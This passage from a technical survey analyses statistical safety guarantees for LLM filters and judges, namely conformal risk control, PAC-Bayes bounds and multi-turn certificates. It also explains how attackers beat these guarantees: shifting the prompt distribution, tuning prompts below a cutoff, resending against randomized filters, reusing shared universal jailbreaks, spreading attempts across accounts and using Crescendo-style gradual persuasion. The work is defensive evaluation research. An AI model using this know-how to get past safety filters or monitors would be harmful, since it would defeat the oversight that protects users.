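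That caution was justified because the detector depends heavily on finding the attacker's exact words in a field. In another test, Rahman and colleagues removed those words from the text the detector could compare, and its score for ranking attacked fields above clean ones fell from 0.76 to 0.39, where 0.5 is chance. With the simplified PACT threshold unchanged, violations averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the separate limits on the new attack reduced violations to 0.04%, but the system then interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

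### When attackers change the distribution

Exchangeability is plausible when the same kinds of users send the same kinds of requests before and after deployment. Attackers have every reason to send something different. Suppose a filter has a certified miss rate of 1%, and 5% of the harmful requests it receives now use a new jailbreak that always gets through. The overall miss rate becomes

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

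For anyone who uses only the new jailbreak, it is 100%.

A known type of attack can also break exchangeability. An attacker can test many wordings against the deployed filter and keep one that scores just below the cutoff. That prompt depends on the cutoff, but the operator collected the calibration prompts before setting it. Swapping the attacker's prompt with a calibration prompt would therefore change the joint distribution, even if both came from the same attack program.

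*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) demonstrates a failure of this kind, in which calibration uses clean data and the attack then exploits a model's tendency to conform to others' opinions. Ordinary changes in data can also break a guarantee. When Kotte calibrated a system on one dataset with a 10% error target and deployed it on another, it missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. The average loss on the new datasets was between 0.40 and 0.84, so meeting the target would have required withholding at least a third of the answers, and up to 82%.

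Several methods try to restore the guarantee, and each requires some knowledge of what the attacker will do.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If the operator knows how the mix of prompts has changed, calibration can give more weight to the prompts that have become more common. Suppose 1% of the calibration prompts were written in a cipher and 20% of harmful requests now are. Each cipher prompt gets a weight of 20, and the rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues applies to the weighted losses. But the largest possible loss is now also 20, so the term 1/(n+1) becomes 20/(n+1). With 999 prompts this term is 2%, so even if the filter catches everything, the operator needs at least 1,999 prompts to certify 1%.

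A jailbreak that never appears in the calibration set can't be handled this way, because no weight makes up for a missing example.

Operators usually have to estimate the weights. Zollo and colleagues used 40,000 scored ordinary queries and 38,961 unscored queries written by people trying to provoke harmful answers. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and derived the weights from it. The ordinary queries alone gave an upper limit of 0.00078 on median toxicity, but the observed value was 0.00083. The reweighted limit of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the observed value. A limit on the median also leaves half of the responses unrestricted.

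The method needs a sample of the attacks in advance. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that a truly adversarial distribution is hard to sample from, because attackers choose attacks the defender didn't anticipate.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Certify or Refuse* that certification can depend heavily on knowing the weights. An operator may want to limit the error rate while answering at least a minimum share of traffic. If the operator knows only an upper limit on how much more common any prompt has become, no procedure can reliably certify both goals over all such shifts, however much data it has. In simulations, a method certified 583 of 1,024 settings when given the exact weights, and 8 when it had to estimate them under a fixed model of how traffic could change.

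### Assuming a limited shift

Another approach is to assume that the new distribution isn't too far from the old one. A common measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. As Rahman and colleagues note, for a threshold fixed before the change,

risk after the change ≤ α + total variation distance

If 5% of requests use a new jailbreak, the distance is 5% and the limit is 6%, close to the actual rate of 5.95%. Random changes tend to do much less damage than the formula allows. When Rahman and colleagues gradually added noise to their detector, the violation rate didn't exceed 2% until the distance reached about 41%, where the formula permits 43%. An attacker chooses the change and can therefore come close to the worst case.

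An earlier bound from Angelopoulos and colleagues is far weaker here because it adds up the distances between the new prompt and every calibration example. With 999 examples at a distance of 5% each, the total is about 50, which is vacuous as a limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) proves a risk bound for RAG systems that uses Hellinger distance, another measure of difference, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound holds with high probability if the new distribution is within distance ρ of the old one. A 5% share of wholly new traffic corresponds to ρ of about 0.16. With a 1% risk before the change and unlimited calibration data, the bound is about 10%. This is higher than 5.95% because it also covers other changes of the same size, including ones that concentrate on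 prompts the system already handles badly.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the limits remained useful up to ρ = 0.2, the value ρ would reach if 7.8% of traffic were wholly new. The experiments, none of which involved an attack, tested Llama 2 7B on four text-generation datasets, measured how closely its output matched reference texts, and simulated changes by reweighting the test examples.

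All these bounds have the same weakness because they require the operator to know the size of the shift. Attackers control the shift and can increase it by sending more of the inputs that work.

### Calibrating against a fixed set of edits

The operator can also calibrate directly for the worst case. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each calibration prompt's ordinary loss with its highest loss over a fixed set of alterations, then apply the usual rule. The resulting guarantee holds on average over prompts, with each prompt's loss taken at its worst alteration in the set.

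This requires knowing the set of alterations and the highest loss within it. An automated search such as GCG isn't enough, because it may miss the most damaging alteration, and the guarantee then fails.

Erase-and-check avoids the search. In suffix mode, its score for a request with a suffix of up to d tokens added is at least the filter's score for the original request, so the loss on the original is an upper limit on the loss with any such suffix. The operator can therefore calibrate on plain requests and get a guarantee that covers all those suffixes, provided the plain requests are exchangeable with future ones.

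### Updating the threshold after deployment

Online methods adjust the threshold as results come in, making it stricter after errors and looser after a run of good answers. They work without a model of the attacker, but they need accurate labels quickly, and they can react to an attack only after a failure.

Kotte tried online updating on the 16 transfers between datasets, and it also missed the target in 14 of them at each of seven update speeds. However, the printed update formula lowers the score required for release after an error, so the system would release more answers instead of fewer. If the experiments used that formula, the result is weak evidence against online updating in general.

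A more serious obstacle is a theorem in the same work, which assumes that the system learns the true loss only for answers it releases and that the data can change in any way. Under these assumptions, no method that sometimes releases answers can guarantee that the error rate among released answers stays within the target, because the next answer could be harmful even after a good record.

A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers met the target on all 16 transfers. On easier data, where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of answers. For a safety filter, such labels would require finding out whether each blocked prompt would have produced a harmful response. A judge could provide some of them, but a jailbreak that fools the judge would make some labels wrong.

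An operator can try to detect when calibration has gone out of date. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations to compare incoming attack prompts with known attack methods. For each known method, they compute how unusual a prompt would be if that method had produced it. Their detector averages this evidence over ten prompts and raises an alarm if no known method fits for three steps in a row.

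The detector identified 45.8% of new attack sources, and a version that used the whole history identified 64.8%. Adding either version to existing filters intercepted 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the detector relies on a continuous series of attack prompts from the same source. An attacker who needs only one or two attempts, or spreads them over several accounts, may succeed before the detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

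## PAC-Bayes bounds for language model judges

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set the threshold of a finished filter. When labels are scarce, a developer may want to use the same examples to train the filter, or to train the judge that labels a model's responses. The error rate on those examples is then a poor guide to the error rate on new ones, because the filter or judge may have memorised the answers. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit how far the training error rate can understate the error rate on new examples. They show that a developer can trust a judge more on new data when it fits the training data well and has a short description.

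### Why a short description helps

If a developer fixes a judge first and it then makes no errors on n new examples, its true error rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the allowed probability that this bound fails. If the developer instead uses the same examples to choose the best of N judges, δ must be divided by N. Training is an extreme case of such selection because it searches through a vast number of possible judges.

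The shares of the allowance don't have to be equal, however. Before seeing the data, the developer can choose a code that gives every possible judge its own string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A judge whose string has L bits gets the share δ × 2^(−L). Under such a code these shares add up to at most δ, so the chance that any judge's bound is false is at most δ, however many judges there are. A judge with no errors on n examples then has a true error rate of at most

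1 − (δ × 2^(−L))^(1/n)

If a judge fixed in advance makes no errors on 792 examples, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.4% at 95% confidence. For a judge trained on those examples that also makes no errors on them, the limit is 8.7% if its description is 100 bits long and 99.98% if it is 10,000 bits long.

General PAC-Bayes theorems replace the shares with a prior, a probability distribution over models that the developer fixes before seeing the data. The penalty for a trained model depends on how improbable it was under the prior. In the example above, a judge with an L-bit description has prior probability 2^(−L), and its penalty is L × ln 2.

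Earlier work applied this idea to a language model's own predictions. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 and proved that its most probable next token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time, so the bound is informative, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as a data point instead of each document, and obtained informative bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These token-level bounds cover only new continuations of passages from the training data, and neither paper bounds how often a model writes something harmful.

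### The bound for a safety judge

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound the errors of a judge that reads a prompt and a response and labels the pair safe or unsafe. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples,

R ≤ [1 − exp(−(λR̂ + K + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n)] / (1 − e^(−λ/n)), for every λ > 0

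The terms are:

- R, the judge's error rate on new pairs from the same source.
- R̂, its error rate on the n training examples.
- K, the penalty for complexity, which is ln 2 times the length of the judge's description in bits. A few of these bits record how long the description is.
- δ, the allowed chance that the training examples were so unrepresentative that the bound is false. Lamb and colleagues use 5%.
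- λ, a free number. The inequality holds for every λ at once, so the developer can pick whichever gives the smallest limit at no extra cost.

If the judge makes no training errors, the best choice is a very large λ, and the bound becomes

R ≤ 1 − exp(−(K + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n)

This is nearly the same as the formula from splitting the allowance. The general version also handles judges that make some training errors.

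A judge has billions of parameters, and describing all of them would make any such bound vacuous. Lamb and colleagues avoid this by starting from a published guard model, a language model already trained to recognise unsafe text. As long as the guard model doesn't depend on the training examples, it can be part of the code and adds no bits to the description, which then only has to cover the change made by further training.

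### An 80-bit update

Developers commonly adapt a large model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Describing this correction still takes hundreds of thousands of bits or more. Lamb and colleagues use a much smaller variant, in which the frozen weights and a random seed determine the possible directions of change, and training sets only how far to move along them.

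Llama-Guard-3-8B has 32 layers. The smallest version trains one number per layer and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, which takes 2 bits, so the 32 numbers take 64 bits. Turning them back into weights requires a scale, which takes 16 bits. Lamb and colleagues use one scale for the whole model and call the result LoRA-GT. Its update takes 64 + 16 = 80 bits. With a separate scale for every layer, the scales would take 512 bits and the update 576.

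Recording the length of the description brings the total to 91 bits, so K is 91 × 0.693, or 63.1. With 792 examples and δ = 5%, the last term in the numerator is 6.7. If the judge makes no training errors,

R ≤ 1 − exp(−(63.1 + 6.7)/792) ≈ 8.4%

The random seed and the choice between training settings add a few more bits. With a separate scale for each layer, the limit would be 41%. A judge that was wrong on 15% of the training examples would have a limit of 33.5% with the 80-bit update. With 300,567 examples instead of 792, that limit would fall to 15.8%, because the penalty is divided by the number of examples.

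Rounding to 2 bits instead of 4 shortens the description but can increase the judge's errors. Lamb and colleagues found that 2 bits gave better bounds on average for their two smaller data sets and 4 bits did for the two larger ones, where each bit saved tightened the bound less.

### Error limits on four data sets

Lamb and colleagues trained five guard models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on four public data sets. The table shows the range across the five models.

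| Data set | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified limit, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

Ordinary LoRA made the fewest errors, but its error bound was vacuous in every case. On BeaverTails, its updates took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Even the smallest update would give a bound of about 84% with no training errors, which is worse than the 50% error rate of random guessing. The size of the guard model mattered much less than the size of the update. On BeaverTails, the bound was 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3Guard model and 16.9% for one about 13 times larger.

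The certified judges are therefore not the most accurate ones, and an ordinary test can give a tighter guarantee for a more accurate judge. The smallest Qwen3Guard model with ordinary LoRA made 17 errors on the 196 Egida test examples. From this count, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper limit of about 15% on the error rate, even with the allowed failure probability split across the six LoRA settings that Lamb and colleagues tried. The PAC-Bayes limit for the LoRA-GT version of the same model is 36.7%.

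The main practical advantage of PAC-Bayes over an ordinary test is that the developer doesn't have to keep examples out of training. This advantage seems small. When Lamb and colleagues compared the two, ordinary tests gave tighter limits once the researchers set aside about 10% of the data on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two limits stayed within three percentage points of each other. Lamb and colleagues also value their bound as an explanation of why small updates generalise well, which a test result can't provide.

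### Harmful responses that get past the judge

Suppose a system withholds every response that the judge flags. A harmful response reaches the user only if the judge wrongly labels it safe, so

P(harmful and released) ≤ R

With the best BeaverTails judge, the certificate guarantees that at most 16.9% of all responses are harmful and reach users. That share can't exceed the share of harmful responses the model produces, so the certificate adds information only when more than 16.9% of the model's responses are harmful. Few operators would deploy such a model. If 1% of responses are harmful, a judge that labels everything safe has an error rate of only 1%, which satisfies the certificate even though every harmful response reaches users.

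The judge's miss rate, the share of harmful responses it labels safe, is at most R divided by the share of all responses that are harmful. If half of all responses are harmful, the judge misses at most 34% of the harmful ones. If a fifth are harmful, it misses at most 85%.

The judge's error also limits what other certificates can guarantee. Sampling bounds and conformal risk control usually count a response as harmful if a judge says so. A truly harmful response either gets that label or is one of the judge's errors, so a certified rate of ε for the label gives

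P(harmful) ≤ ε + R

provided both bounds hold for the same distribution of prompts and responses. A model whose responses are labelled harmful at most 1% of the time would therefore have a true limit of 17.9%. Almost all of that comes from the judge, and testing the model more thoroughly would not reduce it.

A developer could get a more useful guarantee by applying the theorem to harmful examples only, which bounds the miss rate directly but requires many more examples. With an 80-bit update, a 1% limit on the miss rate takes about 7,050 harmful examples with none missed, compared with 299 for a judge fixed before the test. None of the judges in the table came close to a perfect record, so a 1% limit would require a much more accurate judge.

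### The system has to stay the same

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution the judge will meet in deployment, so the model that writes the responses, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the distribution of users' prompts must all stay fixed. In BeaverTails, the responses come from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. The 16.9% limit therefore applies only to errors on Alpaca's responses to the BeaverTails prompts, measured against that data set's labels. Two of the other data sets are even weaker tests of how well a judge assesses responses, because OpenAI Moderation contains only prompts and Aegis counts a prompt-response pair as unsafe whenever the prompt is unsafe.

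An operator who changes the model can label a new sample and recompute the limit. But the judge was fixed before that sample existed, so an ordinary test is valid and needs no complexity penalty. If the judge made no errors on 792 new examples, the test would give a limit of 0.4%, compared with 8.4% from the PAC-Bayes formula.

The guard model must also be independent of the examples. If its original developer had trained it on some of them, it could have memorised their labels without adding to the bits counted in the limit, and the limit would be too low. Lamb and colleagues write that they know of no such overlap, but this is hard for outsiders to confirm for public data sets.

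The training examples can include attacks, as in Egida, a dataset of jailbreak attempts. The resulting bound still applies only to an average over similar attacks and, as with conformal risk control, doesn't cover jailbreaks invented later.

Judges seem to have trouble when the attack, the model or the topic changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels, and reports that their accuracy often fell close to chance under these changes. The responses were unusually difficult to judge, because the researchers kept only those that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful.

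### Models that reproduce harmful training text

PAC-Bayes can also support a pessimistic argument. If a model generalises well from its training data, and some of that data is harmful, the model should produce similar harmful text in response to new prompts. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) tries to prove this for models that have not yet had safety training.

They split each prompt into a topic, such as how to make a cake, and a request that wraps around it, such as "Tell me how to". They assume that a true distribution of responses exists for every prompt and that training teaches the model to imitate it. The loss is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one. Let D_train be the average loss on the n training prompts, and D_harm the average loss on new prompts about harmful topics. If harmful topics make up a share α of prompts, then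 with probability at least 1 − δ,

D_harm ≤ (1/α) × [D_train + √((KL + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))]

KL measures how far training moved the model from the prior. The theorem first bounds the average loss over all prompts. Harmful topics contribute at least α × D_harm to this average, so the formula divides by α. Su and colleagues define harmful topics as those whose true responses are mostly harmful, so a small D_harm means the model answers harmful prompts much as the training text does, with mostly harmful responses.

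They call the bound non-vacuous because they estimate that the square root is below 1. But the bound divides that square root by α, and the result must also be below 1 to be informative, because a total variation distance can never exceed 1. They estimate that KL is roughly the number of parameters, between a million and a billion, and that n, the number of prompts, is above 10 billion. With a billion parameters and 10 billion prompts, the square root is about 0.22. Dividing by the α of 0.2% that they cite from the developers of Llama 2 gives a bound on D_harm of about 112. With a million parameters, the bound is still 3.5.

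Su and colleagues reasonably object that 0.2% is far too low, because it counts only documents in which a classifier flagged enough individual lines, and many lines in a harmful recipe may look innocent. But with a billion parameters, α would have to be above 22% for the bound to rule anything out, even if the model fitted its training data perfectly.

The KL estimate has a more basic problem. Su and colleagues use a prior in which the spread of each parameter is proportional to the size of its weight after training. The theorem doesn't allow this, because the prior must not depend on the training data. The bound also applies to an average over randomly perturbed models, and in their example the typical perturbation is about 70% of each weight's size. A language model with that much noise in every weight would probably write nonsense, which would make D_train large. Nobody can measure D_train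 directly, because the true distribution of responses is unknown.

Su and colleagues also make the questionable assumption that a prompt's topic alone determines which responses are possible, whatever the request. In practice, "Explain how to build a bomb" and "Explain why building a bomb is illegal" have different answers. They reply that when a request changes the possible answers, part of that request belongs to the topic. This preserves the assumption but makes it harder to say when an attacker has kept the topic the same.

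Even so, models without safety training do often repeat the kinds of harmful text they learned from, which supports the conclusion. Experiments are more convincing evidence of this than the theorem.

*Mission Impossible* contains a second theorem, about jailbreaks after safety training, which doesn't use PAC-Bayes. It assumes that training leaves harmful responses possible and that an attacker can shift the model's output probabilities a certain distance towards them. Under these assumptions, an attacker can probably find a jailbreak unless training has concentrated the model's behaviour in a very safe region. But safety training is meant to produce that concentration, and the theorem doesn't show that training must fail to do so. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about the attacker, and a defender needs to know whether a prompt can actually shift the probabilities that far.

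Su and colleagues used the analysis to change a common form of safety training, which penalises a model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. The earlier version may itself give harmful answers to harmful prompts, so they gave it those prompts with an instruction to respond ethically at the start. The average attack success rate across eleven kinds of HarmBench test fell from 42.0% with the standard method to 37.0%.

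## Guarantees over many turns and repeated attempts

Most of the guarantees above, including the limits on a judge's errors, cover a single prompt and a single response. An attacker can continue the conversation or start a new one, so a small chance of failure in each exchange can become a large chance of failure overall.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose that on every turn, whatever the attacker has said so far, the model stays safe with probability at least p. It then stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.36 after 20. For the bound to be 0.90 after 20 turns, p must be about 0.995.

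The turns don't have to be independent, but p must hold after every possible history. A bound for the opening message usually doesn't, because earlier turns change how a model responds. In an example from Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b refused a question about the materials used by the cult Aum Shinrikyo, but answered it after a question about the cult's scientific research. For DeepSeek-R1, their certified lower limit on the failure rate for whole conversations exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cybercrime tests.

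Repeated attempts follow similar arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q = 0.001, the probability that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 63%. Fifty conversations of 20 turns each also give an attacker a thousand attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that multi-turn attacks, like single-prompt ones, can score higher just because they had a larger search budget.

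### Random failures and reusable ones

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of random prompts. System A has a 1% chance of failing each time it receives any prompt, while System B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others. An attacker who sends one random prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of success against A but only 1% against B. Trying 100 different random prompts raises the chance against B to 63%. Once the attacker finds a prompt that makes B fail, it works every time, including for anyone they share it with.

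Real systems fall between the two. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The slower rise suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others.

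*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each harmful request its own success rate. The paper's simplest attack randomly changes letters and capitalisation. After 1,000 tries per request, it had succeeded on 93% of 159 requests to GPT-4.1-mini and 98% of those to Llama-3.1-8B. A forecast based on each request's observed success rate over 100 tries predicted only 77% for GPT-4.1-mini, because it assigned a rate of zero to requests with no successes in those tries.

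Feng and colleagues assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests on which all N tries fail then shrinks roughly as a power law, in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many requests are very hard. Suppose that share is 40% after 100 tries. With α = 0.4, it is still about 16% after 1,000, compared with 0.01% if all requests were equally hard. Across their tests, this approach cut the average forecasting error from 12.0 percentage points to 1.7. The result is still a forecast, and it depends most on the hardest requests, for which testers have the least data. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a clean power law.

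A defence that uses randomness can make a reliable refusal unreliable. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomized defences can be less secure than deterministic versions. If a filter that uses random noise misses a certain prompt 1% of the time, an attacker can resend the prompt until it gets through. Using the same noise for identical prompts would prevent this, but the attacker might get new noise by changing one character.

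A universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, is the most valuable failure for an attacker to reuse. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that none was found for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. These are improvements, but an attacker has to find a jailbreak only once and can then reuse it until the developer blocks it.

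### A conversation as a game

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to prove a better bound than pᵏ. Their framework, Multi-Turn Certified Robustness (MTCR), treats a conversation as a turn-based game. The state is a list of numbers that summarises the conversation so far. The attacker sees the state and chooses a message within a fixed number of edits of a reference message. The model responds, which produces a new state. The goal is to bound the probability that all k states are safe when the attacker plays as well as possible.

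MTCR first groups similar states into modes, which might correspond to topics. It bounds the safety of turns that stay within a mode separately from that of turns that move to another. In one example, a 20-turn conversation changes mode three times. Turns within a mode are at least 98% safe and turns that change mode are at least 70% safe, so the bound is

0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.243

This bound should be compared with 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008, because p is the safety of the worst turn and can't be 0.9 when some turns are only 70% safe. Liu and colleagues compare it with 0.9²⁰, or 0.122. Against the correct figure, modes appear to raise the bound enormously, but only because the example limits the attacker to three changes of mode. An attacker who could change mode on every turn would bring the bound back to 0.7²⁰.

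The other structure is safety persistence. Each safe state has a margin, which is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system has (α, β)-persistence if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin with probability at least β. (This α is unrelated to the one in the forecast above.) The probability of k safe turns is then at least βᵏ.

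Liu and colleagues say that this improves on pᵏ when β is greater than p, but β can't exceed p. β is the guaranteed probability of persistence, which requires the next state to be safe and also to keep enough margin, while p is the guaranteed probability of safety alone. Their estimates for Llama 2, 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, therefore can't both be correct.

They also prove that exponential decay is unavoidable without some structure. Their example is a system that ignores the conversation and draws each new state at random, with probability p of being safe. The chance of k safe turns is then pᵏ, so no proof could guarantee a higher probability. Because βᵏ also decays exponentially, a guarantee that stays useful over long conversations requires the risk to shrink from turn to turn. If the chance of failure were at most 1% on the first turn, 0.5% on the second, 0.25% on the third and so on,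 the total would stay below 2% however long the conversation lasted.

### Certified and observed safety on six models

Liu and colleagues tested MTCR with 150 harmful requests from AdvBench. They sorted 500 safe conversations into four modes, allowed five character edits per message, and estimated each mode's safety from 100 randomly edited prompts. They then ran two attacks 100 times each: one made random edits on every turn, and the other imitated Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards a harmful one. A run counted as safe only if every turn was safe.

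| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Observed, random edits, 5 turns | Observed, gradual attack, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Observed, gradual attack, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 58% | 46% | 8% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 66% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 72% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 76% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 85% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
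| GPT-4o | 55% | 88% | 78% | 32% | 62% |

Even taken at face value, the best certificate allows GPT-4o to fail in up to 45% of five-turn conversations. Llama 2's certified safety rate falls to 2% after 20 turns, compared with an observed rate of 22% under the gradual attack.

Observed safety was higher than the certified figure in every test, but it might have been lower under stronger attacks. The gradual attack followed fixed scripts. For a request about picking locks, the script began with home improvement, moved on to how locks work, and ended with the original request. The real Crescendo attack adapts to the model's answers and, as Liu and colleagues note, has succeeded nearly 100% of the time against commercial models in fewer than ten turns.

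### Where the certificate fails

The theorem covers only small edits to reference messages. Liu and colleagues state this limit clearly and present the Crescendo results as measurements. Someone who gradually persuades a model writes entirely different messages, which the certificate doesn't cover. The edit budget is also unclear in places. One example of a permitted change deletes the word "detailed", which takes eight character edits when the limit is five.

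The way Liu and colleagues estimate safety is a more serious problem because it affects small edits too. The theorem needs p and β to hold for the worst edit in every safe state, but the experiments measure an average over random edits. A 48-character request has about 10¹⁶ versions with five characters replaced. If one edit in a thousand always produced a jailbreak, a random sample of 100 edits would include no such edits 90% of the time, even though the worst-case safety would be zero. Their Clopper–Pearson limit on β only accounts for sampling error in the average.

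The procedure can also underestimate how safe a model is. It sets the required margin at a level that about 95% of the safe samples meet, so about 5% fail by construction. With 100 samples, a model that never gave an unsafe response would get a β of about 0.89 after the Clopper–Pearson correction, and a persistence bound of only about 10% for 20 turns.

The certified figures in the table come from a formula that combines modes with persistence. With the same inputs, it equals the mode bound multiplied by β once for each change of mode, so it cannot exceed that bound. Yet for Llama 2 over five turns, Liu and colleagues report 36% for the combined formula and 34% for modes alone. The figures are therefore better read as rough estimates of how models cope with random typing errors than as certificates.

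### Caps on attempts

If every attempt has at most a 0.1% chance of success, whatever the prompt, a cap of ten attempts limits the total risk to 1% per account. An attacker with 100 accounts still gets 1,000 attempts, so the cap works only if the operator can recognise accounts that belong to the same person.

A cap also does little against a jailbreak that the attacker prepared elsewhere or can find quickly. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP refined each attack over repeated attempts, but more than half of its successes came at the first step (247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1).

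Users can get around individual caps by sharing a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates what would happen after someone published one. The simulation assumes that publication doesn't change how often users attempt misuse. This seems optimistic, since a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

### Monitoring that accumulates evidence

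An operator can also look for evidence of an attack that builds up over time. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a test that scores a model's output after each step and computes how many times more likely the scores so far are for an unsafe output than for a safe one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 20, a safe output has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm, however many steps it has. An operator could run a similar test on all the messages from one account.

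This guarantee requires knowing how the scores are distributed for safe outputs, and it weakens if that distribution is estimated from data. More importantly, it limits false alarms but not missed attacks, so an attacker whose messages all look ordinary may never trigger the alarm.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks risk across a session to try to detect such attacks, including harmful requests split into harmless-looking fragments. It provides a benchmark but no proven limit on missed attacks. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a guarantee on the running error rate that holds at all times, but individual harmful responses can still occur.

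### Bounds on a whole session

A session guarantee can divide a limit on total risk among the steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) does this for agents that make a series of decisions. For example, limiting the risk to 0.05% at each of 20 steps keeps the total risk to at most 1%. The steps needn't be independent, because the total risk is never more than the sum of the individual risks.

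However, each step then needs a much stricter guarantee. With conformal risk control, a 0.05% risk limit requires at least 1,999 calibration examples per step. Those examples must also resemble the inputs the agent will see at that step, which an attacker may already have influenced through earlier steps.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) gives an agent a risk budget that is used up as it works. Before each step, the system estimates the risk in the worst cases and compares it with the remaining budget. If the step is too risky for that budget, the system looks for another action, and it stops the workflow once the budget is used up. This would bound the session's total failure probability if each estimate were a proven upper limit on the chance of failure at that step. But the estimates are empirical, and an attacker could make them too low by finding a kind of failure missing from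 the data.

Testing complete conversations avoids having to divide the risk among turns. Wang and colleagues count a conversation as one failure if any response in it is catastrophic, so their bound covers every turn. For a typical cybercrime goal, with randomly ordered questions and occasional jailbreaks, Amazon's Nova Premier had no failures in 50 conversations, which gives an upper limit of 7.1% on the probability of failure per conversation. Even if future conversations come from the tested distribution, the chance of at least one catastrophic response could be as high as 52% for someone who starts ten conversations.

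## How the guarantees compare with real attacks

The certificates described so far can't be ranked by their numbers, because the numbers measure different things. Erase-and-check's certified detection rate of 100% applies to a filter's verdict, the best multi-turn bound of 55% applies to a whole conversation, and VALID's limits below 10⁻¹⁰ apply to a single sentence. A more useful comparison is which attackers each certificate covers, and what the most similar attackers it doesn't cover would do.

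### Ten certificates side by side

The table groups the certificates by the inputs they cover. For VALID and CaMeL, the guarantee still holds under the attack in the last column, but the attack causes harm that the guarantee doesn't limit.

| Certificate | What it limits | Inputs covered | Assumption that carries the proof | Headline result | First realistic attack outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
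| *Every input within a small change* | | | | | |
| Erase-and-check | share of harmful requests a filter misses | a request plus up to d added tokens | the original request survives intact | 100% of 120 test requests flagged | a paraphrase |
| Randomized smoothing | change in a filter's averaged verdict | a request with a few tokens replaced | the attacker inserts and deletes nothing | average radius of 2.02 tokens | a paraphrase |
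| RobustRAG | loss of accuracy in answers | search results with a few hostile passages | most passages are genuine | 69% accuracy with one hostile passage in ten | one author with several pages |
| MTCR | chance of an unsafe turn | conversations with small edits to each message | the worst edit is no worse than the average one | at least 55% safe over five turns | gradual persuasion in new words |
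| *The average over a fixed distribution* | | | | | |
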